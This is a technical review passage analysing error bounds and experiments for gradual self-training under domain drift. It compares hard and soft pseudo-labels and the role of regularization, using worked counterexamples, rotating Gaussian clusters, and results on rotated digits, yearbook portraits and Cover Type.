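Each application of the theorem multiplies the bound by another factor. Starting from a loss of 1%, with a factor of 4 and $\alpha^*=0$, the bound is 4% after one step, 16% after two, 64% after three and above 100% after four. Smaller steps don't help much, since the factor never falls below 2. Even with almost no drift, the bound passes 100% after seven steps. Splitting a fixed amount of drift into more steps can make the bound worse. For a total movement of 2 with $R=1$, the factors multiply to 216 over three steps, 256 over four and about 411 over five. With $\alpha^*=0$, a loss of zero stays at zero after any number of steps.

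Kumar and colleagues show that the exponential growth can actually occur. In their example, a regularized student trained on hard labels never corrects its first mistakes, and the number of mistakes keeps doubling. A slightly modified version has data on a line with $R=1$ and a teacher with weight 1 and offset 0. Half the data are negative examples at $-10$. The positive examples are at 1, except for 1% of the data at $-1$, which the teacher mislabels. Then a group slightly smaller than this 1% moves left from 1 in three steps of 2/3.

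1. At $1/3$, the group still gets the right label but has too little margin. Raising the offset would help it, but would take just as much margin from each mislabelled example at $-1$. Those are slightly more numerous, so the boundary stays where it is.
2. At $-1/3$, the group has crossed the boundary and gets the wrong label. Lowering the offset would improve the fit to that label, but would cost the many examples at 1 more. The boundary stays again.
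3. At $-1$, the group joins the examples that were wrong from the start, and the student fits all the labels with zero loss.

The share of errors has nearly doubled, so a group twice as large can make the same move next. Over fifteen steps, the error rises from 1% to above 30%, even though the model with weight 1 and offset 5 would have classified every example correctly throughout, with zero loss. The drift was gradual and the student used both regularization and hard pseudo-labels, but its early mistakes held the boundary in place against each new group.

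In the published version of the example, the mislabelled points lie at $-0.1$ and each doubling takes two steps. The unchanged model is then only a local minimum of the ramp loss. If the mislabelled share is $\alpha_0$, the unchanged model has a loss of $1.15\alpha_0$ on the first new batch, while a student with an offset of 0.5 has a loss of $\alpha_0$ and corrects the mislabelled points. A student that starts at its teacher's weights and takes small steps would still not move, but the theorem concerns the global minimum. Moving the mislabelled points to $-1$ fixes the example. Each doubling then takes three steps, and the growth is still exponential.

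### Why the loss needs a cap

The proof used the ramp loss's cap of 1 twice. Kumar and colleagues show that the hinge loss, which has no cap, can leave the student wrong on every example after two steps. Their example resembles the two-point one, but its first coordinate drifts and it includes a few outliers. Of the positive examples, 90% start at $(1,1)$ and move to $(1/3,1)$ and then $(-1/3,1)$. The other 10% stay at $(-1/2,9)$. The negative examples are the positive ones reflected through the origin. The source model has weights $(1,0)$ and mislabels only the outliers.

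On the middle batch, the 90% pull the second weight up, towards the coordinate that never drifts. The outliers have the wrong label and pull it down. There are one-ninth as many outliers, but they are nine times as far out in that direction, so the two pulls cancel. The first weight is already at its limit and the hinge loss is convex, so $(1,0)$ minimizes the loss. Any offset between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ gives the same loss, and the example uses 0. On the last batch, the student mislabels the 90% as well, and further training cannot help.

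The table compares this student with one that uses only the second coordinate and would classify all three batches correctly. Both losses are measured on the middle batch against the teacher's labels.

| Student's weights | Hinge loss | Ramp loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The better student has a hinge loss of 10 on each outlier, which is enough to make its overall loss higher than the copy's, but its ramp loss on each outlier is only 1. Every student that minimizes the ramp loss here lies between $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0,1)$ and classifies the last batch correctly, including the outliers that the teacher got wrong.

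This doesn't make the ramp loss clearly better in practice. The two losses are identical near the teacher's weights, so $(1,0)$ is a local minimum of the ramp loss too, and a student that starts there must cross a small barrier in the loss (here less than 0.001) to reach the better solution. The example also depends on extreme inputs. If outliers make up 1% of the data, they have to be 99 units out to balance the rest, so the problem is less serious when the inputs have a bounded range.

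### The same process without drift

Even when the data do not change, repeated self-training can increase the ramp loss, but Kumar and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds it is at most $(T+1)$ times the starting loss $\alpha_0$. Ten rounds can therefore raise a 1% loss to at most 11%, whereas applying the one-step theorem ten times would allow it to grow by a factor of more than 1,000.

The proof also tracks $U$, the model's average ramp loss against its own labels. $U$ is large when many examples lie near the boundary, whatever their true class. It never exceeds the loss against the true labels, so it starts at or below $\alpha_0$. Retraining cannot increase $U$, because the student fits the teacher's labels at least as well as the teacher does. The student's loss against the true labels is at most its loss against the teacher's labels plus the teacher's loss against the true labels,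 so each round adds at most $U$, and therefore at most $\alpha_0$, to the true loss.

The step in which $U$ cannot increase fails under drift, because drift keeps bringing new examples close to the boundary. In the doubling example, each group passes through $1/3$ and $-1/3$, and retraining does not affect how large the next group is.

Self-training can do some harm even with unlimited data and no drift. Suppose half the data is negative and lies at $-10$. The other half is positive, with 1% of all the data at 0, 0.9% at 1 and the rest at 10. The teacher has weight 1 and a boundary just to the right of 0, so it mislabels only the 1%. The student, again with $R=1$, cannot give both small groups a margin of 1, because they are only 1 apart and the teacher has given them opposite labels. It fits the larger group instead of the smaller one, so its boundary moves to 1 or beyond. The true loss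 rises from 1% to 1.9% in one round.

### A bound that grows in proportion to the number of steps

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, object that the exponential bound does not match experience, since a fairly large number of intermediate domains usually helps. They obtain a much slower one. With $\varepsilon_t$ for the loss of the model at step $t$ on its own domain, and $\Delta$ for the average distance between successive domains,

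$$\varepsilon_T\ \le\ \varepsilon_0+O\!\left(T\Delta+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

Here $O$ hides constants and $\tilde O$ also hides logarithms. Each step now only adds to the old loss, without multiplying it. The bound covers many losses besides the ramp loss. The later journal version, by He and colleagues, gives the same argument. Both papers treat hard labelling as a minor change to the loss, which could suggest that the choice between hard and soft labels matters little.

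The bound rests on a lemma about a single fixed classifier. If the classifier's score changes by at most $R$ per unit of distance, its losses on two domains differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. For the ramp loss, the constant is $\sqrt{R^2+1}$. The lemma also applies to a source model that is never retrained, so that model satisfies the same kind of bound, $\varepsilon_0$ plus a multiple of $T\Delta$, without the terms for finite batches. The slower-growing bound therefore gives no reason to self-train.

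The table compares the two bounds when $R=1$, the starting loss is 1%, data is unlimited, $\alpha^*=0$ and every example moves the same distance. The path-length bound uses the constant from the lemma.

| Step size | Steps | Margin bound | Path-length bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.01 | 7 | above 100% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 20 | above 100% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4% | 72% |
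| 0.5 | 3 | 64% | above 100% |

The path-length bound is tighter when the data move only a short way in total. After about 0.7 units, it reaches 1, the highest possible ramp loss, and is no longer informative. The margin bound worsens quickly if the source model makes mistakes, but if the starting loss is zero, it stays at zero over any distance. Gradual self-training is meant for large total shifts, where an unchanged model would fail, and only the margin bound can be informative there.

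The two results are consistent on the doubling example. Each group that moves is twice as large as the last, so the drift, measured by average movement, also doubles at each step. The error grows exponentially in the number of steps but only in proportion to the total distance travelled.

The label type matters in one line of the proof. Wang, Li and Zhao define self-training as fitting the student's outputs to the teacher's. To bound the student's loss, they set the two equal on every example in the batch, which for soft labels is the copying solution from the two-point example. The proof then bounds the student's loss by bounding the teacher's, and the method is stable because the student's outputs match the teacher's. In the slides for their conference talk, Wang, Zhao and Li (2022) describe another step as "treating the pseudo-label as if they were ground-truth".

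With hard labels and a limit on the weights, the equality fails because a student that rebuilds its margin must give different scores from its teacher. The one-step result also fails, as the fixed-data example shows. That result implies that the student's loss equals the teacher's when there is no drift and data is unlimited, but in the example the loss rises from 1% to 1.9%. A hard-label student can do better than a copy of its teacher, as in the sliding example, or worse, as in the fixed-data example. A bound that covers hard-label students would need at least one more term for the loss that retraining can add on unchanged data.

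The result shows that copying the teacher adds little error when the total drift is small. It leaves out what the student is supposed to gain by moving away from the teacher, so it does not show that hard labels are unnecessary. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), a later extension, also favors copying, more visibly. It derives a similar bound with an extra term that grows with the distance between each student's weights and its teacher's, so all else equal, a student that never moves gets the best guarantee.

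Wang, Li and Zhao also minimize the bound over the number of steps, $T$. The optimum is the larger of two quantities. One is the total distance divided by the largest permitted average step, and the other is always below 1 when the constants are set to 1, as in their derivation. The bound is therefore smallest with the fewest steps that the permitted step size allows. In their experiments, however, the target error first fell as they added steps and then rose. The bound explains the rise, because each step adds sampling error, but not the fall. The experiments used Kumar and colleagues' code with dropout and batch normalization on, so they do not test whether a student can do without regularization.

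Later work still uses hard labels. For example, *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) defines self-training with the sign of the teacher's score as the label.

Kumar and colleagues thought that slower error growth would require either stronger assumptions about the data or a different algorithm, and they doubted that a better algorithm existed. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Saberi, Najafi and colleagues, 2024) uses both a stronger assumption and a different algorithm. It assumes that every domain belongs to a known family of distributions. At each step, the method trains a model to do well on all members of that family within some distance of the current pseudo-labelled data, and it widens the distance when the previous model's error was larger. If the previous error was at most $u$, the new one is at most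 $g(2\lambda u+\eta)$. Here $\eta$ is the size of the shift, $\lambda$ sets how much a changed label counts towards distance, and $g(r)$ bounds the lowest worst-case error any model can achieve over family members within distance $r$.

Whether errors accumulate depends on how steeply $g$ rises. If $g$ is a straight line with slope above $1/(2\lambda)$, each step multiplies the old error by more than 1 and the bound grows exponentially. If $g(r)\le r/(3\lambda)+\alpha$ for some constant $\alpha$, each step multiplies the old error by at most 2/3, and the bound settles at $3\alpha+\eta/\lambda$ however many steps follow. In the margin theorem the corresponding multiplier is $2/(1-\rho R)$, which is never below 2. Saberi and colleagues get a multiplier below 1 by using knowledge of the distributions' shape, which for two Gaussian clusters removes the accumulation altogether.

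## Two rotating clusters: how fast each kind of student catches up

For two Gaussian clusters, we can calculate exactly where each kind of student ends up after every round instead of relying on bounds. The positive class is centred at $\mu$ and the negative class at $-\mu$, and both have variance 1 in every direction. The classes are equally common. Their centres lie at distance $|\mu|=2$ from the origin, and the clusters rotate together about the origin by 3° per round.

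The best boundary passes through the origin at right angles to $\mu$. It misclassifies 2.3% of the points, because the clusters overlap slightly. A linear model whose weights point at an angle $\beta$ to $\mu$ misclassifies a share $\Phi(-|\mu|\cos\beta)$ of them, where $\Phi(m)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $m$. Only the angle affects the error, so we describe each student by its lag, the angle between its weights and $\mu$ after it has retrained.

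Every student below is linear, has unlimited data and minimizes the squared loss (the squared difference between its score and the label). The arrangement is symmetric, so the best offset is always zero.

### Soft labels without a penalty

The soft label for an input $x$ is the teacher's own score, $w\cdot x$. A student with weights $w'$ minimizes the average of $(w'\cdot x-w\cdot x)^2$. A copy of the teacher is a minimizer, as in the two-point example, and here it is the only one because the clusters spread out in every direction. So the lag grows by 3° per round. The error is 4.2% after 10 rounds and 16% after 20. After 30 rounds the boundary runs along the line that joins the two centres, and the model is right half the time.

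### Soft labels with a penalty

Now add a penalty $\lambda\lVert w'\rVert^2$ to the loss. Let $S$ be the average of $xx^\top$, which for these clusters is

$$S=I+\mu\mu^\top$$

The objective is then $(w'-w)^\top S\,(w'-w)+\lambda\lVert w'\rVert^2$. Its gradient is zero when $S(w'-w)+\lambda w'=0$, so

$$w'=(S+\lambda I)^{-1}S\,w$$

Multiplying by $S$ scales a vector's component along $\mu$ by $1+|\mu|^2=5$ and leaves its perpendicular component unchanged. With $\lambda=1$, the student therefore keeps 5/6 of the teacher's weight along $\mu$ but only 1/2 of the weight perpendicular to it. The tangent of the weight vector's angle to $\mu$ is the perpendicular weight divided by the weight along $\mu$, so each round multiplies the tangent by $(1/2)/(5/6)=0.6$.

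If the student lags the clusters by an angle $a$, their next turn increases the lag to $a+3°$, and retraining cuts it to about $0.6(a+3°)$. The lag therefore settles at $a=4.5°$, where the student's error is 2.31%, compared with 2.28% for the best classifier.

The penalty also shrinks the weights by about 17% per round, so after 30 rounds only 0.4% of their original length remains. The scores become tiny, but no predicted class changes here. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, found the same two effects in models that refit their own soft predictions on a fixed training set. Each round multiplies every direction by $d/(c+d)$, where $d$ is the strength of that direction in the data and $c$ is the strength of the penalty, so weak directions fade first. A few rounds can therefore reduce overfitting, but with enough rounds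 the whole solution shrinks to zero.

When the penalty is small and the batches are large, the angle shrinks at a rate that matches the formula Takahashi derived for soft-label students with squared loss.

### Hard labels without a penalty

With hard labels, the student fits $\mathrm{sign}(w\cdot x)$, and the least-squares solution is

$$w'=S^{-1}\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{sign}(w\cdot x)\,x\big]$$

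The average on the right is easiest to picture as follows: flip every point that the teacher labels negative to the opposite side of the origin, then take the mean position. Let $u$ be the unit vector along the teacher's weights, $m=|\mu|\cos\beta$ the distance from each centre to the teacher's boundary, and $\phi$ the height of the standard bell curve. The mean is

$$(2\Phi(m)-1)\,\mu+2\phi(m)\,u$$

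The first part is the true centre multiplied by the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones. The second part comes from the teacher, whose boundary cuts through the edge of each cluster. Points further along $u$ are more likely to get a positive label, which pulls the mean towards $u$. For $|\mu|=2$ and a small lag, the first part has length 1.91 and the second only 0.11.

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ divides the component along $\mu$ by 5 and leaves the rest alone, so

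$$\tan\beta'=\frac{(1+|\mu|^2)\,2\phi(m)\sin\beta}{|\mu|\,(2\Phi(m)-1)+2\phi(m)\cos\beta}$$

For small angles, the factor on the tangent is $5\times0.108/2.017$, or about 0.27, and the lag settles at about 1.1°. The weights do not shrink from round to round, because taking the sign discards the length of the teacher's weights. The length of the student's weights settles at about 0.40, whatever it was at the start.

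*Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* derives the same mean, with correction terms for finite batches, but uses it as the new weight vector without dividing by $S$. In our example that would give a factor of about 0.05. A student gets the same result from a single gradient step starting at zero weights, or from an extremely strong penalty. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, also find that hard pseudo-labels account for most of the gain from retraining on fixed clusters with noisy labels.

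A student with both hard labels and a penalty has a factor of $0.27\times0.6=0.16$, the product of the two separate factors, because the penalty acts on the hard-label mean just as it acts on the teacher's weights.

The ranking of the two middle students depends on the penalty. A larger $\lambda$ lowers the soft-label factor toward $1/(1+|\mu|^2)=0.2$. Above about $\lambda=11$, the soft-label student catches up faster than the unpenalized hard-label student, but its weight vector shrinks by more than two thirds each round.

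The ranking also depends on the starting angle. The soft-label factor is 0.6 at every angle, but the hard-label factor rises from 0.27 near zero to 0.55 at 45° and 0.75 at 60°, because a badly aligned teacher's boundary cuts through the middle of the clusters. A hard-label student more than about 69° behind a new batch corrects less than 3° per round and can no longer track the clusters. A soft-label student with $\lambda=1$ can recover from about 85° behind.

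### Why a student moves at all

A student corrects its teacher only if an exact copy of the teacher would have nonzero loss, counting any penalty. With soft labels and no penalty, a copy has zero loss, so no other student can do better. Adding a penalty that grows with the length of the weights gives the copy a nonzero loss, and shrinking the weights across $\mu$ lowers that loss more than shrinking them along $\mu$. With hard labels, no linear student can reproduce the labels, because its score varies smoothly from point to point while the labels are all $-1$ or $+1$. The best fit leans towards the centres of the clusters.

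This explains why hard labels work here without explicit regularization, although they failed in the two-point example. There, a copy of the teacher with scaled-up weights had zero hinge loss. Here, the squared loss also penalizes scores beyond 1, so scaling up the weights does not help, and no separate limit on them is needed.

The result would not carry over to a student that could apply a nonlinear function to its linear score. With a steep S-shaped function, for example, the student could match the hard labels as closely as we like while keeping the teacher's boundary. The correction therefore depends on the model being too simple to fit its labels exactly, and a flexible neural network may not be that simple.

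A student can correct its teacher only if it is unable to copy it, but that does not guarantee a correction. The student may settle on a compromise whose boundary is the same as its teacher's or worse.

### Clusters that overlap heavily

If the centres are only 0.5 from the origin, the best classifier is wrong 31% of the time, and the order of the two middle students reverses.

| Student | Factor at distance 2 | Lag | Factor at distance 0.5 | Lag |
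|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, no penalty | 1 | grows 3° per round | 1 | grows 3° per round |
| Soft labels, $\lambda=1$ | 0.60 | 4.5° | 0.90 | 40° |
| Hard labels, no penalty | 0.27 | 1.1° | 0.98 | keeps growing |
| Hard labels, $\lambda=1$ | 0.16 | 0.6° | 0.88 | 30° |

The hard-label factors apply to small lags. At this distance, the unpenalized hard-label student can correct at most about 0.3° per round, so it falls behind the clusters and reaches chance level after about 32 rounds, only two rounds later than a model that never changes. The soft-label student with a penalty barely keeps up. It can follow a turn of at most 3.02° per round, so its lag is much larger than the 27° that the small-angle calculation would give. Its error is about 35%.

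Hard labels correct so little because the two clusters have nearly merged into one. The mean in the hard-label formula now has a part of length 0.70 along the teacher's direction and a part of only 0.19 towards the true centre. When the data form a single Gaussian cloud and the teacher's boundary passes through its middle, the least-squares student is exactly parallel to its teacher, whatever the angle of the boundary. This explains why *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* finds that a student does not improve when there is no gap between the classes. The data in that problem form one Gaussian cloud, slightly stretched along $\mu$.

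The penalty works even without a gap between the clusters, because it removes proportionally more weight from the direction with less variance. At $|\mu|=0.5$, for example, the variance is 1.25 along $\mu$ and 1 across it. When $|\mu|$ is small, one round with $\lambda=1$ reduces the tangent by a share of about $|\mu|^2/2$, while one round on hard labels reduces it by only about $|\mu|^4/3$. The two students are equally fast when $|\mu|$ is about 1.25. Above that, hard labels are faster than this penalty by a growing margin. At $|\mu|=3$, one round multiplies the tangent by 0.03 for the hard-label student and by 0.55 for the soft-label student.

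*Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* also calculates the effect of a penalty on hard-label students in the problem without a gap. The improvement per round is the same as for our soft-label student with the same variances. When hard labels contribute nothing, all the improvement comes from the penalty, so the kind of label the teacher supplies makes no difference.

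### When the largest variance has nothing to do with the classes

So far, the direction that separates the classes has also had the most variance. Now suppose the centres are again at distance 2 and stay still, but the points also vary along a second direction, where both classes have mean 0 and variance 9. The best classifier ignores that direction, so its error is still 2.3%.

The matrix $S$ now stretches by 5 along $\mu$ and by 9 along the irrelevant direction. In each round, a soft-label student with $\lambda=1$ keeps 5/6 of its weight along $\mu$ and 9/10 of its weight along the irrelevant direction, so the tangent of the angle between its weight vector and $\mu$ grows by a factor of 1.08. A student that starts 5° off is more than 45° off after 32 rounds, and its error has risen from 2.7% to 27%. With more rounds, its error approaches chance level. A stronger penalty increases the growth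 factor, which approaches 9/5 as $\lambda$ grows.

The penalty stops the student from copying its teacher, but each round moves the student towards the direction of largest variance and away from the direction that separates the classes. Repeated multiplication by $S$ is the basis of power iteration, a standard method for finding the direction in which data vary most, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* describes the penalty's effect as power iteration. A penalty on soft labels therefore helps only if the classes differ along the direction of largest variance.

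An unpenalized hard-label student does much better here. The teacher's contribution to it is nine times as large along the irrelevant direction, but $S^{-1}$ divides that component by nine, so the factor for small angles is still 0.27. Adding the penalty raises the factor only to 0.29.

But hard labels can also lead the student in the wrong direction if the irrelevant variation forms separate groups. Suppose the second direction splits the data into two groups centred at $-2$ and $2$, whatever their class. The data then form four clusters at the corners of a square, and the unlabelled data don't show which of the two directions separates the classes. An unpenalized hard-label student that starts less than 45° from $\mu$ turns towards $\mu$. One that starts further away turns towards the second direction, and each round makes it more confident in a classification that is right half the time.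 Only the source labels can put the student within 45° of $\mu$.

### Exact recovery under a stronger update

The students above always trail behind the moving clusters. Kumar and colleagues prove that a different form of self-training has no lag at all after each round. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- Each class is a round Gaussian cluster, centred at $\mu_t$ or $-\mu_t$ in round $t$. The spread can change between rounds but must be the same in every direction. The proof also takes the classes to be equally common.
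- The centres never come closer to the origin than some distance $B$, and they move by at most $B/4$ per round. Otherwise a small shift could be indistinguishable from the two classes swapping places.
- Unlabelled data are unlimited.
- The source weights lie within 1/4 of the best weight vector of length 1, which points along $\mu_0$.

The update is

$$w_t=\arg\min_{w}\ \mathbb E\big[f(|w\cdot x|)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w\rVert\le 1,\ \ \lVert w-w_{t-1}\rVert\le \tfrac12$$

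Here $f$ is any continuous, nonincreasing loss that is strictly decreasing between 0 and 1, such as the hinge, ramp or logistic loss. The objective is the model's loss against its own hard labels, like $U$ in the proof for data without drift. Under these assumptions, $w_T$ is exactly $\mu_T/\lVert\mu_T\rVert$, the best classifier for the target, however many rounds there are. Errors do not build up as they do in the margin theorem, because each round removes them completely.

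If the centres stay at distance $B$, the theorem applies to turns of up to about 14° per round and a source model that starts up to about 14° off. This easily covers our example, and also clusters at distance 0.5, where the unpenalized hard-label student could not follow even a turn of 1°.

The difference arises because a student in ordinary self-training fits labels that its teacher fixed in advance, while the labels in the objective above change along with $w$. Minimizing that objective is therefore like relabelling and retraining on the same batch until nothing changes. The squared-loss example shows this effect, although the theorem excludes the squared loss, which rises again for scores beyond 1. At distance 0.5, one round on hard labels multiplies the tangent by 0.98, and 40 rounds on the same batch halve it. With 40 rounds per batch, the hard-label student would settle at a lag of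 about 3°.

### The reflection argument

The proof has to show that the best weights $w^*$ have a lower loss than any other allowed weights $w$. Longer weights always lower the loss, so we only need to compare weights of length 1.

1. Draw the line halfway between $w$ and $w^*$, and pair each point $p$ on the $w^*$ side of it with its mirror image $p'$ on the other side.
2. The reflection swaps the two classifiers. The score of $p$ under $w^*$ equals the score of $p'$ under $w$, and the other way round. If every point were as common as its mirror image, the two classifiers would have the same loss.
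3. The point $p$ has the larger score in absolute terms under $w^*$, and so the lower loss. Its mirror image has the lower loss under $w$.
4. Points like $p$ are more common than their mirror images. The squared distances from $p$ to the two cluster centres have the same sum as those from $p'$, but they are more unequal, because $p$ is close to one centre and far from the other. The density falls off exponentially with squared distance, so one short and one long distance give a higher total than two middling ones.

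The classifier $w^*$ is thus better on the more common member of every pair, and its total loss is lower.

Step 4 requires the clusters to be equally wide in every direction. Otherwise, a reflection can move a point from a sparse region to a dense one, so the proof does not cover data like the example above with the irrelevant direction.

The argument applies only to weights near $w^*$. The objective does not use true labels, so $-w^*$, which swaps the two classes, has the same loss as $w^*$. This is why each update is limited to moving the weights by at most 1/2. The previous weights start within 1/4 of the old best weights, and the best weights move by at most 1/4 per round, so the update can always reach the new best weights but never the reversed ones.

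### What the theorem does not prove about the algorithm

Kumar and colleagues assume that each round finds the lowest point of the objective within the allowed region, and they leave whether self-training reaches it to future work. The objective is not convex, and earlier work had shown only the much weaker result that a round of self-training never increases it. At distance 0.5, a single round lowers our hard-label student's loss but hardly moves the boundary.

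*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) answers this question for clusters that do not move. Before each small gradient step, the algorithm relabels the examples with the current model, using hard labels. After each step, it rescales the weights to length 1, which acts as regularization. If the starting error is below a fixed constant, the final classifier's error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible after about $d/\varepsilon^2$ unlabelled examples in $d$ dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. The clusters must be round, with a single peak and tails that are not too heavy, but they need not be Gaussian.

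For Gaussian clusters, Frei and colleagues' formula for the constant allows a starting error of at most about 0.16%, or half that with the logistic loss. Even the best classifier achieves an error this low only when the centres are at least 2.95 from the origin, so the guarantee does not cover our clusters at distance 2, let alone 0.5. Constants in such proofs are usually far from tight, and in our calculation hard-label students improve from much higher starting errors.

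One could extend the result to drift by running the algorithm on each batch in turn until the error is close enough to the best possible. The guarantee would then also hold for the next batch, provided the starting error stays below the constant after the shift.

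## Rotated digits and yearbook portraits: the experiments

The exact results for rotating clusters assume linear models and data of a known shape. Kumar and colleagues also tested gradual self-training on a small neural network and real photographs, where their theorems give no guarantees. They then removed regularization and hard labels in turn to see how much each contributed.

### Four kinds of drift

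The simplest test uses synthetic data from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, whose positions and shapes change steadily from random starting values to random final ones. The model is logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights. It gets 500 labelled examples, followed by ten batches of 500 unlabelled ones. Each cluster's centre travels about 14 units in total, or 1.4 per batch. The two centres stay at least about 10 units apart, and the standard deviation in any direction is at most 0.32. The classes therefore never overlap, and the drift in one batch is at most about a third of the margin.

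The second data set starts from 50,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. Each image appears at only one angle, so the network cannot follow a single image as it turns. The 5,000 labelled training images are rotated by 0° to 5°. Another 42,000 unlabelled images run in order from 5° to 60°, and the 2,000 target images lie between 55° and 60°. Each batch of 2,000 unlabelled images is rotated about 2.6° further than the last. The data set has ten classes, whereas the theory covers two.

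The portraits are photographs of American high school seniors, ordered by year, and the task is to classify them by gender. The first 2,000 images, from 1905 to 1935, are the source, half for training and half for validation. The next 14,000, up to 1969, form seven unlabelled batches, and the next 2,000, up to 1973, are the target. Nobody controlled the pace of change. The share of girls also varies by year, which breaks the theorem's assumption of constant class shares.

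In the conference version of the paper, Kumar and colleagues moved the Gaussian clusters to an appendix and added a data set called Cover Type. The task is to predict the kind of forest on a plot of land from 54 measurements. They sorted the plots by distance from water, so the data drift over space instead of time. The 50,000 plots nearest water are the source, the next 400,000 are unlabelled and the last 50,000 are the target.

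The image network has three convolutional layers, followed by 50% dropout, batch normalization, and a linear layer. It classifies 97% to 98% of held-out source images correctly. Each round of self-training drops the 10% of the batch with the least confident predictions and trains on the rest for 10 epochs (digits) or 20 (portraits). Kumar and colleagues chose these numbers using only source data and ran every method five times.

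### Gradual against direct adaptation

The table gives the average accuracy on the target in percent. The methods that skip the gradual order get as many rounds of self-training as the gradual method. For the clusters and digits, the method that trains on the target alone also gets as many unlabelled examples. The last row, which only the conference version reports, is a reference model that learns from true labels.

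| Method | Gaussian clusters | Rotated digits | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source model | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 | 62.8 |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| Self-training on all batches pooled | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 | 64.3 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 | 70.4 |
| Trained with true labels | not reported | 91.5 | 92.3 | 79.6 |

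Direct self-training on the target barely improves on the source model in any of the experiments. On the digits, about two thirds of the teacher's initial labels are wrong, and further rounds on the same images cannot repair that. Pooling all the batches uses the same data as gradual self-training but ignores the order. This fails on the digits but nearly suffices for the Gaussian clusters, probably because a single straight boundary can separate the two classes at every stage of the drift.

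Kumar and colleagues write that the gradual method closes over half the gap between the source model and the one trained with true labels. It closes 94% of the gap on the digits, 50% on the portraits and 45% on Cover Type, so the claim depends mostly on the digits.

The margin theorem's bound is also loose on the digits. The network's error grows from 2% or 3% to about 12% over 21 rounds, roughly half a percentage point per round, while the bound would let a starting loss of 2.5% pass 100% after six rounds. When Kumar and colleagues halved the batches to 1,000 images, the network needed twice as many rounds but reached 90.4% accuracy, slightly better than before. At least on these data, the benefit of smaller steps outweighed the added risk of error from more rounds.

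On the portraits, the advantage of gradual over direct self-training depends on how long the model trains. With 50% more epochs, the gradual method's accuracy stayed level at 83.9%, but direct self-training rose from 76.9% to 80.7%, shrinking the lead from 6.9 points to 3.2.

### Taking out regularization or hard labels

To test regularization, Kumar and colleagues trained a source model without dropout or batch normalization, then self-trained from it with either both or neither. Both versions start from the same model, so any difference arises during self-training. To test hard labels, they kept the regularization and replaced the hard labels with the teacher's probabilities.

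| Data | Both ingredients | No regularization | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clusters | 99.3 | 84.6 | 90.5 |
| Rotated digits | 83.8 | 45.8 | 44.1 |
| Portraits | 82.6 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Cover Type | 73.5 | 70.7 | 63.2 |

According to the paper's introduction, accuracy on the rotated digits falls from 88% to 46% without regularization. But the 88% comes from the main experiment, in which the source model was also regularized. The like-for-like fall is from 84% to 46%.

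Only the digits give strong evidence for both regularization and hard labels. On the portraits, soft labels lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and the 90% confidence intervals just overlap (80.1 ± 1.8 with soft labels, 82.6 ± 0.8 with hard labels). On Cover Type, removing regularization lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, again with overlapping intervals. Using soft labels lowers accuracy less than removing regularization does on the clusters and the portraits, but more on Cover Type.

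Kumar and colleagues suggest that soft labels may work well when the data are inherently uncertain. Cover Type looks like such a case, since even the model given true labels is only 80% accurate. But soft labels did worst there, at 63.2%, no better than the source model. The interval is ± 8.5 points, so this result is weak evidence either way.

Five runs measure how much the result depends on the random initial weights and the order of training, but not how much it depends on the choice of data. The experiments used only four data sets and no large network.

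### What "no regularization" removed

The theorem assumes a limit on how much the model's score can change per unit of distance in the input space. In the conference version, Kumar and colleagues extend the theorem from linear models to any model that obeys such a limit. Neither dropout nor batch normalization enforces one, so the experiment tests the looser claim that some form of explicit regularization matters.

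Besides regularizing, batch normalization rescales a layer's outputs using the mean and spread of the current data, so when the data drift, it removes part of the drift without any labels. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues on photographs with artificial damage such as noise and blur, recomputing only these statistics on the new images cut the average error from 43.5% to 20.4%. The digit network uses batch normalization on a single layer, so the effect there is probably smaller. Still, some of the 38 points that the network lost may come from losing this adjustment rather than from losing a margin. No run switches off dropout and batch normalization separately or replaces them with a weight penalty.

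Both weakened versions still beat the source model on the digits, by 12 to 14 points. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that implicit regularization has some effect. For the unregularized student, this fits Soudry and colleagues' result on linear models. The soft-label student's gain needs a different explanation. That student trained with dropout, so even an exact copy of the teacher would have something to learn, because the teacher labels with all its units active while the student trains with half of them switched off.

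On the portraits, the unregularized student gained about one point on the source model, which is within the noise.

An unregularized student might also catch up with enough training. Kumar and colleagues tried 50% more epochs on the portraits but report the result only for regularized models.

### Ten times as much data

Kumar and colleagues used a simpler version of the digit task to test the prediction that extra unlabelled data cannot replace regularization. They rotated the same $N$ images by 3° at each of 20 steps, so the network only had to recognize familiar images at a new angle.

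| | N = 2,000 | N = 5,000 | N = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 28.3 | 29.9 | 33.9 |
| No regularization | 55.7 | 53.6 | 55.1 |
| With regularization | 93.1 | 91.7 | 87.4 |

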